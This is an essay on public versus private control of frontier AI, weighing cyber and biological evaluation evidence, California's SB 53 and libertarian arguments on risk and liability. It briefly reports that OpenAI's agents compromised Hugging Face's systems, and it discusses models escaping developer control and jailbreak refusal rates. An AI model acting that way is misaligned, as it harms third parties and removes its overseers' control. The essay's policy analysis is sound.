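# Public or private control of potentially catastrophic AI, and the case for nonproliferation-style limits

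## What does it mean to control an AI system, and how dangerous are the most capable ones?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, and some of these companies now say their systems could help people mount serious cyberattacks or make biological weapons. This has started a dispute over who should control these systems. Some people, many of them libertarians, defend private ownership even of technology this dangerous. Others want the state to have the final say or to own the systems. A third proposal, nonproliferation, comes from arms control and would limit how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability, as governments tried to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

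### From chips to customers

Few organisations can pay for the compute, meaning chips and the processing they do, needed to make a frontier model. Even large developers rent it. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers of the cloud computing for Claude Opus 5. The developer first pretrains the model on large and varied datasets, from which it acquires language, and then shapes it through post-training into an assistant that behaves as intended. The result is a very long list of numbers called the model weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy can run it and alter it.

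The developer can then distribute the model in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests through an app or an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another). Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, but then nobody can recall the copies others have made.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, list the points along this route where someone can intervene. Sellers of chips and cloud computing can screen their customers, and a government can ban some sales, as the United States did in October 2022 with AI chips bound for China. A developer can make the model worse at harmful tasks during training, as OpenAI did when it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. After training, the developer can check who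 its customers are, filter their requests and the model's answers, and cut off abusers. Some interventions instead restrict other things an attacker needs, such as the ingredients of a chemical weapon.

Most controls on customers and requests work only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had a safety filter that users could switch off by deleting a few lines of code. How well such controls limit access to dangerous capabilities therefore depends a good deal on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

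With closed weights, a developer can sell one model as two products. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards (measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests). Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos, which Anthropic set up for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only to customers in its trusted-access programmes and customers of its security product.

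### Four powers

"Control" of an AI system covers at least four powers: owning the system, deciding whether it gets built, deciding who gets access, and deciding what they use it for. One company often has all four, which makes it easy to forget that different parties can hold them.

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, owning the AI model's weights did not settle who controlled its use. Anthropic's investors own the company, and through it the weights. Its managers decide whether to train a new model, although they would struggle to train one if the cloud companies refused them chips. Anthropic also chooses its customers, who included the US military. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute writes in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* that Anthropic wanted a veto over two applications, fully autonomous lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon's position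 amounted to "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it", even though it did not own the weights. The dispute ended in severe penalties for Anthropic.

Wroe thinks the Pentagon's position is defensible for now, where the military answers to elected civilians, but doubts that governments can remain just customers and occasional regulators once AI is used throughout civil life. He also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that it might be better if building AGI "were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. A government project would give the state the decision to build, and presumably ownership too. A milder measure, such as a licensing law that requires developers to get official permission before they train or release a model, would give the state a veto over building but leave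 ownership with the firm.

### Who holds it, and how many

The dispute centres on whether the holders of a dangerous technology are private or public, and whether they are few or many. A holder is someone who can run the technology independently, which for AI usually means having a copy of the weights. A customer who sends requests to someone else's server is not a holder.

| | Few holders | Many holders |
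|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Claude Mythos 5.2: Anthropic keeps the weights and serves only verified organisations | The model whose weights the Chinese company Baidu published in November 2026 |
| **Public** | Nuclear weapons, which nine states possess | CalCompute, California's plan for a public computing platform |

The public row is the weaker one because no government is publicly known to own a frontier model, so it uses nuclear arsenals as a substitute. CalCompute would be a state-owned platform, preferably at the University of California, but it would offer computing to many users and would not itself be a model. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

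Nonproliferation tries to keep a technology in few hands, while nationalisation means government ownership or direction of AI developers. Either can happen without the other. A government could seize every AI company in the country and then give the model weights to a dozen allies or post them online. It could also bar anyone new from entering the field and leave three private firms in control of the technology, which would fully achieve the goal of nonproliferation. An argument that companies cannot be trusted with a technology is therefore not enough to justify limiting its spread, and the reverse is also true.

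For now, private companies control the most capable AI models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's flagships, all with closed weights: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Carbon from Google, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Qwen4-Max from the Chinese company Alibaba. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of general ability, and took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon. Google led so recently that it seems safer to count it as a leader alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, although the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier a two-horse race between the other two.

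### What counts as catastrophic

"Catastrophic harm" means mass death or damage on a very large scale, which is too loose for a statute. California's legislature drew a line in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which it enacted in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

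- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model, for this purpose, is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning.

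The exclusions matter as much as the threshold. The definition leaves out information available in much the same form elsewhere. It also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so the same deaths from the same model may or may not count depending on who was using it. The words "single incident" could also exclude a long run of smaller attacks, however large the total. The computing threshold measures how much computation went into a model, which is only a proxy for what the model can do. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it is not a licensing law.

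### Evidence on cyberattacks

The case that frontier models are dangerous is strongest for cyberattacks. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It was the first model OpenAI had put at that level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists two abilities, either of which is enough for the rating. One is to find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention. The other is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

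OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days. Security experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that ran commands on the underlying machine once someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control.

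These are real products rather than puzzles, so the result is hard to dismiss. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the outcome. The rating did set OpenAI back, since the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen protections. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. However, a frightening rating is also good advertising for a security product. A more important limitation is that the published evidence concerns finding and exploiting flaws. *Path to Astra* describes no complete attack on an organisation whose staff were defending it.

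The rating also doesn't describe what an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. The test results reflect the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. For everyone else, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also uses further filters. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might halt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

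The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving industrial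 control systems, which the earlier version had failed.

AISI acknowledges that the test networks were small and had no active defenders, and that the models started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests show that a model can take over a small, badly defended network once it has initial access. Many real organisations have networks like this, so this limit offers little reassurance. AISI says it cannot tell whether the models could also take over well-defended systems.

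Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines this argument in a review of the public evidence. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who predicted disaster on release day, but it is weaker evidence about the underlying ability, because GPT-5.5 was not an open-weight model and OpenAI could still monitor and block its users.

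### Evidence on biological weapons

Assessing biological risk depends much more on judgement. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to design a new one. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as a CB-1 model and concludes that it does not reach CB-2.

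Anthropic applies the CB-1 label as a precaution, not because it has measured an effect on would-be weapon makers. It wrote of Mythos 5.1, a similar model, that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the lower threshold, so the company assumes the worse case and adds safeguards to match.

The CB-2 finding relies on experts who tested Opus 5.5 by hand. The model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that a user without expertise in the area would miss. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card called the same conclusion for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment,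 highlights how heavily these decisions depend on human-run evaluations. Few outsiders could repeat those evaluations. Fable 5.2, which is stronger than Opus 5.5 on almost every ability Anthropic tested, came out two months later.

The best public experiment on actual laboratory work points to a smaller danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory, without teaching them the techniques. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many participants completed three tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and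 producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference well within chance. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get through more steps of each task before getting stuck. In an unplanned analysis pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a mild hindrance to a substantial help.

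The trial does not show that AI is useless to a novice. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also didn't have to do some of what a real attacker would, such as obtain materials and set up a laboratory. The result is also consistent with Anthropic's caution, since a person with a basic technical background may get more out of a model than a beginner who cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

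The trial ran from June to August 2025, and participants got GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model they used, about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Anyone who cites the trial to show that the models of late 2026 are harmless has to argue that a year of progress made little difference to beginners in the lab. That is possible, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

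## Do libertarian principles allow private ownership of catastrophic technology?

Libertarians disagree about this, although most start from the same rule, that no one may threaten or commit violence against another person or their property, except in defence against someone who does. The American economist Murray Rothbard, in *War, Peace, and the State* (1963), calls this rule the fundamental axiom of libertarian theory.

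The rule clearly forbids murder and theft, but it is much less clear about an act that only might hurt someone. A man with a nuclear bomb in his basement has not yet harmed anybody, and neither has a company that trains a model able to break into corporate networks. If every risk counts as aggression, then so does driving, because drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it. But if no risk counts, the man's neighbours may not intervene before the bomb explodes. Almost nobody accepts either conclusion, so libertarians need some way to decide which risks count, and much of their disagreement about dangerous technology comes from this question.

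### Small risks

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, David Friedman (1995) shows how hard it is to decide when imposing a risk on someone counts as aggression. Friedman, an economist who thinks private firms could supply even courts and police, has no wish to help the state. If someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at you and pulls the trigger, that is plainly aggression, even if the chamber turns out to be empty. It is harder to say whether it is still aggression if the revolver has a thousand chambers, or a million. A pilot who takes off in a small plane also imposes a tiny chance of death on the people below without their consent.

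Friedman argues that counting only significant risks as rights violations doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must decide which risks are significant. If my rights over my body and property are absolute, that somebody ought to be me, and I could ground every aircraft. He makes the same point about light from a flashlight and the carbon dioxide in a person's breath, both of which cross property lines without permission. He concludes that the rule against aggression cannot settle these cases alone and that we have to look at consequences. Someone who weighs consequences can't rule out a ban on private AI development in advance, but has to compare the ban's drawbacks with the harm it would prevent.

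Consent removes the libertarian objection to some risks. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), a Cato Journal article about disputes such as those over nuclear reactors and laboratories that hold virulent organisms, distinguishes risks that people have accepted from risks that others impose on them. An airline passenger has accepted the risk of a crash, but someone who lives under the flight path has not. Similarly, an AI company's customers may have agreed to its terms, but a hospital that an attacker hacks using the company's model has not. Catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who have not agreed to them.

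### Nozick on risk and compensation

The most developed libertarian answer comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He wanted to defend a minimal state, which provides little more than police, courts and defence, against anarchists who thought that any monopoly on force violated people's rights. He imagines a territory where most people pay one private agency to protect them, while a few independents punish wrongs on their own judgement. An independent might punish or kill the wrong person. Nozick thinks the agency may stop an independent beforehand if the probability of wrongful punishment is high enough, even if it falls short of certainty.

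To work out when prevention is legitimate, he pictures a line around each person that marks what others may not do to that person. He then asks whether others may cross the line if they pay compensation. He defines full compensation as leaving the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. His objections to a system of paying afterwards matter here because such a system would allow a great deal of dangerous activity.

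Some wrongdoers escape. Let G be the gain from a crossing and p the chance of being caught. Someone who is caught pays compensation to the victim (C), suffers the personal ordeal of arrest and trial (D), and covers the cost of the investigation and trial (E). Deterrence looks weak if

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

If an offender stands to gain $10,000 and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected gain is $8,000, so being caught would have to cost more than $40,000 to outweigh it. Compensation for a $10,000 loss is far less than that, which is why Nozick allows penalties on top of compensation.

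Paying compensation afterwards also sets an unfair price. Suppose I would let you use my land for $100 and you would pay up to $500. If you use it without asking and then compensate me fully, I get $100 and you keep all $400 of the benefit. If you had asked first, we would have bargained over how to split that $400.

The objection Nozick finds most interesting to allowing assaults as long as victims are compensated is that people would live in fear. Suppose someone tells you that he may break your arm next month, and that if he does he will pay you $2,000, which would fully compensate you for the injury. You would probably spend the month afraid, and if he picks another victim, nobody compensates you for that fear. Allowing such assaults therefore harms many people who are never assaulted, which gives the public a legitimate interest in prohibiting them. The prospect of losing a car for a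 while, with full compensation, does not cause the same fear. Some injuries, such as death, may be impossible to compensate at all.

Nozick does not prohibit every act that crosses the boundary of someone's rights without consent, because people would then face punishment for accidents, and often nobody can identify or reach the potential victims beforehand. He allows some acts that don't cause fear if the actor pays for the damage, particularly where getting agreement first would be very costly.

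Deciding which risky acts to prohibit is harder still. One possible rule prohibits an act when the probability of harm to a person times the size of the harm reaches a fixed value. But in the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum amount of harm to use as the cutoff. Nozick admits that he finds it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to set one.

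The rule has another defect for catastrophic technology, because it limits the expected harm to each person separately. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the man next door, and a bomb has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in a city of a million people. Each resident faces the same risk from the bomb as the neighbour does from the machine, so a cutoff for each person would treat the two alike, even though the bomb could kill a million people and the machine only one.

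### What a ban would owe the people it restricts

Nozick thinks that when a risky act may be prohibited, those who benefit from the ban sometimes owe compensation to those it restricts. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. The man might never have hurt anyone, but in a society built around cars he now needs taxis or a chauffeur. The people who are safer because of the ban must compensate him for this disadvantage. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains how Nozick uses this principle to defend the state. The dominant protection agency may stop people who haven't joined it from enforcing their own rights, because the danger to others is so great, but it must compensate them.

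The duty to compensate has limits. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him no compensation. Similarly, a factory's neighbours who forbid an especially dangerous process don't owe its owner for lost profits, provided that he has other ways to earn a living. Compensation is due only if the ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with a normal situation, and losing the most profitable option isn't enough to meet that test.

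Nozick did not write about frontier AI, but his reasoning extends to it fairly directly. A company that could no longer train its most dangerous model but still sold weaker ones would resemble the factory owner and be owed little or no compensation. A researcher who lost the only tool she could use to do her job would have a stronger claim to it. The fear argument also applies, but it is an awkward basis for policy because people's fear of a model can be out of proportion to its danger, especially when the developer has kept the test results to itself. Nozick himself worries that fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we prohibit assault if people who grew up amid random violence got used to it.

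Later in the book he adds a principle that helps the owner of dangerous technology. No one may forbid an act merely because it makes a later wrong more likely, if the act would be harmless unless the actor then decided to do wrong. For example, a country may attack a neighbour that has started the countdown on a weapon, even if the weapon would probably fail. But it may not attack a neighbour because that neighbour is getting stronger and might become aggressive, even if harm is equally likely.

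On this view, owning a bomb with no intention of using it looks permissible, but keeping one that could go off by accident does not, because an accident can happen without anyone deciding to use the bomb. The same distinction would give a government stronger grounds to stop a company that might lose control of its AI than a company whose AI was safe when used honestly but useful to criminals. A follower of Nozick would have to separate these two dangers, which current policy debates often treat together.

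### Objections to Nozick

Peter Railton (1985) argues in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that natural property rights, which philosophers usually trace to John Locke, do not favour laissez-faire once we apply them to pollution. People have long associated the two because these rights protect private property so strongly. But smoke that drifts into your lungs or settles on your crops has crossed a boundary, just as a burglar does, and if rights are absolute, the factory's usefulness to other people is no excuse. A libertarian who takes property rights more seriously therefore seems obliged to shut down more industry.

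Libertarians can reply that ordinary risks are a fair trade. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, since each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends. This argument works reasonably well for driving, where most people both impose and bear the risk, although Nozick objects that a child who dies in an accident never got the benefit. It works badly for frontier AI, because a handful of companies would impose the risk on billions of people who impose no comparable risk in return. Those people may benefit from cheaper software or better medicine, but Railton's point still holds, because receiving a benefit they did not ask for does not mean they consented to the risk.

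Other critics object to the foundations of Nozick's theory. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, an MIT doctoral thesis, calls Nozick's solution for risky but non-aggressive acts radically mistaken and blames his method of deriving principles of justice from an imagined world without a state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step. If Warren is right, the state loses its special claim to police dangerous technology, but the owner doesn't gain a right to keep it. Nozick's state has no rights that individuals lack, so everyone has the right to stop a sufficiently dangerous act, even if there is no state.

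A more modest solution looks at how someone imposes a risk. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a right against negligent, reckless or intentional risk, combined with a liberty to act in other ways. This allows careful driving but forbids keeping a bomb in a garage. For AI, it would shift attention to whether the developer tested the model, protected the weights and took warnings seriously. But somebody still has to decide what reasonable care means for a technology nobody has handled before. If even the most careful developer would leave a substantial chance of catastrophe, it may be reckless to build the model at all.

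### Weapons that cannot be aimed

Some libertarians avoid probabilities by asking what kind of weapon the owner has. In Rothbard's example, a man who has been robbed may use force against the thief, but may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. If he does, he becomes a criminal himself, whatever his motive. A rifle's owner can stay within this limit by aiming at an aggressor, but a nuclear weapon's owner can't, except in the unlikely event that everyone in a huge area is a criminal. Rothbard concludes that using or threatening to use a nuclear weapon is always a crime, condemns the weapons' existence, and makes nuclear disarmament the highest political goal. He also holds that killing millions is worse than killing one, so he takes into account the number of victims, which the cutoff for each person left out.

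Rothbard's principle implies that no one can legitimately hold nuclear weapons, so it does not support transferring them from private to public control. He thinks states have an even weaker claim to them than individuals do, because states fund wars through taxes and kill civilians in them. An article in Mises Wire observes that this gave him an unusual combination of views, since he supported both nuclear disarmament and the right to bear defensive arms.

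Libertarian economist Walter Block and his co-author Matthew Block (2000) argue in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* that a weapon is legitimate if its owner can use it purely in defence and confine the damage to aggressors. This is harder in crowded places, so the more people live nearby, the less powerful a weapon someone may own. In their examples, if a thousand people were spread evenly across Jupiter, each could keep an atom bomb in the basement, while on an Earth as packed as a crowded phone booth, even a pistol might be too much. They plot the permitted power of a weapon against population density as a downward-sloping curve, but do not claim that anyone could measure the two on a common scale.

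The rifle passes their test in an ordinary city. Its owner may miss, but according to a note in Block's reprint of the article, a person only has to be able to aim the weapon, since no weapon is perfectly accurate. The nuclear bomb fails in the same city because the owner could not use it against an attacker without killing neighbours as well. Block and Block do allow for defensive use in space, for example against an approaching meteor. They argue that this doesn't let everyone keep a bomb, because the owner would also need a rocket, which costs billions of dollars. That answer is not very secure because it depends on the price of rockets, and they concede in a note that cheap rockets could bring the problem back.

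Block and Block say that an owner who only wants to admire his bomb may display the empty shell instead. They would let people run nuclear power stations, aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, all of which could also kill bystanders, because they don't consider these weapons. Where the owner and his neighbours disagree about what an object is, they rely on the neighbours' view or on what a reasonable person would conclude.

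Fegley and Dominiak (2021) argue in *Property Rights and Gun Control* that banning private possession of such weapons abandons libertarianism. They hold that only acts can violate rights, and that possession is a status rather than an act. Buying a bomb is an act, but someone can do it in secret, and a threat has to be communicated to someone. Nor is the purchase an imminent attack, so it doesn't justify force in self-defence. They also reject neighbours' fears as grounds for a ban, because some people feel threatened by any neighbour with a semi-automatic rifle, and a rule that deferred to such fears would let them ban those rifles too.

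Their criticism of subjective fear seems right to me, because a rule needs some evidence of danger. But their solution is weak for weapons of mass destruction. They want property owners to agree on which weapons are allowed, as a nightclub can ban guns and let customers decide whether to stay. A bomb's blast covers thousands of properties, and one owner who refuses to sign can endanger all of them. Waiting until an attack is imminent makes sense with a rifle, since there is usually time to duck or shoot back, but with a bomb there may be too little time left to save the city.

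### Applying the test to an AI model

Block and Block do not discuss AI, so what follows applies their test to a dual-use model (one with both peaceful and destructive uses) that can find flaws in software and answer advanced questions about biology.

Libertarians would first ask whether the AI model is a weapon. Most customers use such a model to write programs or summarise documents, so it looks more like the virus laboratory than the bomb, and its owner would be allowed to keep it. But the answer may depend on how the developer has packaged the model, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. It is unclear how to apply a test designed for physical objects to one set of weights that becomes a different product when someone changes the safeguards.

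Even if the model counts as a weapon, it can be used defensively, because a company can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software without touching anyone else's computers. Even an attack can have a single target. The model therefore passes the test for cyberattacks, although a self-spreading program written with its help might not. Population density matters little here, since the internet resembles the crowded phone booth in that an attacker can reach a connected computer from anywhere.

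A contagious pathogen fails Block and Block's test as badly as a nuclear bomb, because nobody can confine an epidemic to the guilty. But an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen is only one ingredient of the weapon. Block and Block consider a bomb whose trigger is a mile away from the rest of it, and find no principled distance at which the parts become legal. They also reject as absurd a ban on stockpiling every material that could go into a bomb. An AI model that gives instructions to someone with no laboratory is a remote ingredient, while the same model connected to automated laboratory equipment is much closer to an assembled weapon. Their test therefore gives clear answers for the rifle and the bomb but leaves the AI model to a reasonable person's judgement, which is roughly where a regulator would start.

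### Freedom to compute, and Buterin's alternative

Libertarian-leaning writers on AI usually begin with the freedom to own computers and run what one likes on them. Montana wrote a version of this freedom into law in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act, the first of its kind in the United States. The act allows state and local government to restrict the private ownership or use of computing for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This resembles the demanding test that American courts apply to limits on fundamental rights.

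Despite its name, the law allows some restrictions. Preventing mass death is about as compelling as a government interest can be, so a narrow rule against models that help build biological weapons might well survive a legal challenge. A general licensing requirement for large training runs would be harder to defend, because opponents could point to milder alternatives. The law puts the burden of proof on the government, which fits the libertarian presumption in favour of liberty, but it binds only Montana and cannot stop Congress from regulating AI.

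Freedom to publish would protect the release of model weights as well as their private use. Its defenders treat code and weights as expression, an argument that programmers also made in the encryption disputes of the 1990s. This freedom matters more for nonproliferation than the freedom to use a model privately, because posting a dangerous model online may add millions of holders, while running one at home adds one.

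In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration (the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic). He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, vaccines and better indoor air, and to avoid depending on a central authority for protection. Buterin takes the danger from advanced AI seriously, but he also fears that whoever controls it could gain lasting power over everyone else, so he doesn't want to trust any one company or government with it.

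His approach works well for products with an obvious defensive purpose. An air filter, for example, protects its owner from an engineered virus but doesn't help anyone make one. General-purpose models are harder to sort, because a model that can find a flaw for the owner to fix can also find it for an attacker. Distributing such a model widely helps defenders only if they act on what they learn at least as fast as attackers do. Large software companies may manage this, but a small hospital with old computers probably won't.

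Buterin has acknowledged that defence may not be enough. In a follow-up in January 2025, he first favoured liability, the usual libertarian remedy. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut the available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that need weekly authorisation from several international bodies. A single authorisation would cover all chips, so nobody could switch off a rival's and keep their own running. This is a very strong limit, but it is consistent with his preference for dispersed power, since no one would gain a monopoly from the pause.

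### Is AI only information?

Opponents of restrictions often say that AI is unlike a bomb because it is information, or a general tool like electricity. Nozick's principle about later decisions gives this argument some support. He observes that the principle would protect a person who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, since nobody loses money unless a reader decides to rob a bank. A developer who publishes model weights could claim the same protection.

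However, Nozick leaves open whether acts with no purpose except to help wrongdoers may be prohibited. He also denies that one person's guilt reduces another's, writing that responsibility "is not a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out". Someone who persuades another person to commit a crime can share the blame for it. This would not condemn a developer who publishes a model for honest research, but a user's later decision does not automatically excuse a developer who wanted the harm.

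The comparison with alarm plans is also becoming less accurate. A burglar has to read the plans, understand them and do the burglary. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models carried out a 32-step takeover of a simulated network by themselves. Someone who downloads a model like that gets the labour as well as the instructions. OpenAI's agents likewise compromised Hugging Face's systems themselves, rather than just informing a person who then chose to attack. Calling model weights "information" because of how they are stored therefore doesn't explain much about what happens when somebody runs them.

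A better argument is that AI is a general tool. A ban on nuclear bombs deprives ordinary people of almost nothing, while a ban on a capable model would take away many harmless uses, so a libertarian can reasonably demand more evidence before accepting a ban on the model. But a model's usefulness doesn't make the worst outcome less severe. Aircraft are general tools too, and a pilot has no right to fly a defective one over a city, even if the passengers consent.

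Much of the dispute is therefore about how much evidence to demand. In a passage that Block and Block quote, Rothbard says that the right course is to do nothing when it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression, and that guilt requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. By that standard, the laboratory trial in which beginners with AI did no better than those without it would not justify restricting models for fear of biological weapons. But the standard was designed for deciding whether to punish a person after a crime that the court can examine. Applied to an epidemic, it would mean waiting until people had died. Nozick's protection agency, which may stop a dangerous person before he acts, seems a better guide.

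## Can liability, insurance and competition restrain private developers?

Nozick's agency steps in before anyone gets hurt, but many libertarians would rather leave developers free to act and then make them pay for the harm they cause. If courts set damages equal to the harm, a profit-seeking developer will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and will drop a project that does more damage than it earns. Officials don't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile, because the developer knows its own model best and now has a reason to work that out itself.

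Liability works well for ordinary accidents. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of wrecking a stranger's records, which are worth $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so a developer who would have to pay for the damage gains from any fix that removes the risk for less than that. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could trace many AI harms to a particular system and company, which they can rarely do with damage from greenhouse gases.

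### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm cannot lose more than it has, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid a catastrophe whose damage would exceed its assets. The economist Steven Shavell described this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, only because the utility itself can lose no more than $100 million.

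Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safety programme that costs $3 billion a year and halves the risk would cut society's expected loss by $5 billion but the firm's by only $500 million, so the firm does without it. The firm would also keep running the model if it earned $4 billion a year, despite the $10 billion of expected harm.

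Shavell's model generalises this. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, L the harm and y the firm's assets. Society does best when x + p(x) × L is as small as possible, but a risk-neutral firm with assets below L minimises x + p(x) × y. It stops spending on care when another dollar would reduce its expected liability by only a dollar. If the harm is ten times the firm's assets, that dollar would reduce the expected harm by ten dollars.

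The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, than under strict liability, where it pays for the harm regardless. Suppose the programme that halves the risk costs $800 million. Under strict liability, the programme still saves the firm only $500 million, so the firm declines it. Under negligence, a firm that adopts the programme escapes liability and saves the full $1 billion, so adopting it is worthwhile.

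However, the firm then pays nothing for the $5 billion of expected harm that remains. Victims also have to prove negligence, which Weil points out would require them to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current American law, he notes, "don't build the model" does not count as one.

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to sue or no court to hear the case. After others, courts would still function but the cause would be unclear. If an engineered virus spread around the world, investigators might never find the person who made it, let alone establish whether he relied on a particular AI model, a textbook or his own training. Compensation for a death may also be impossible, as Nozick noted.

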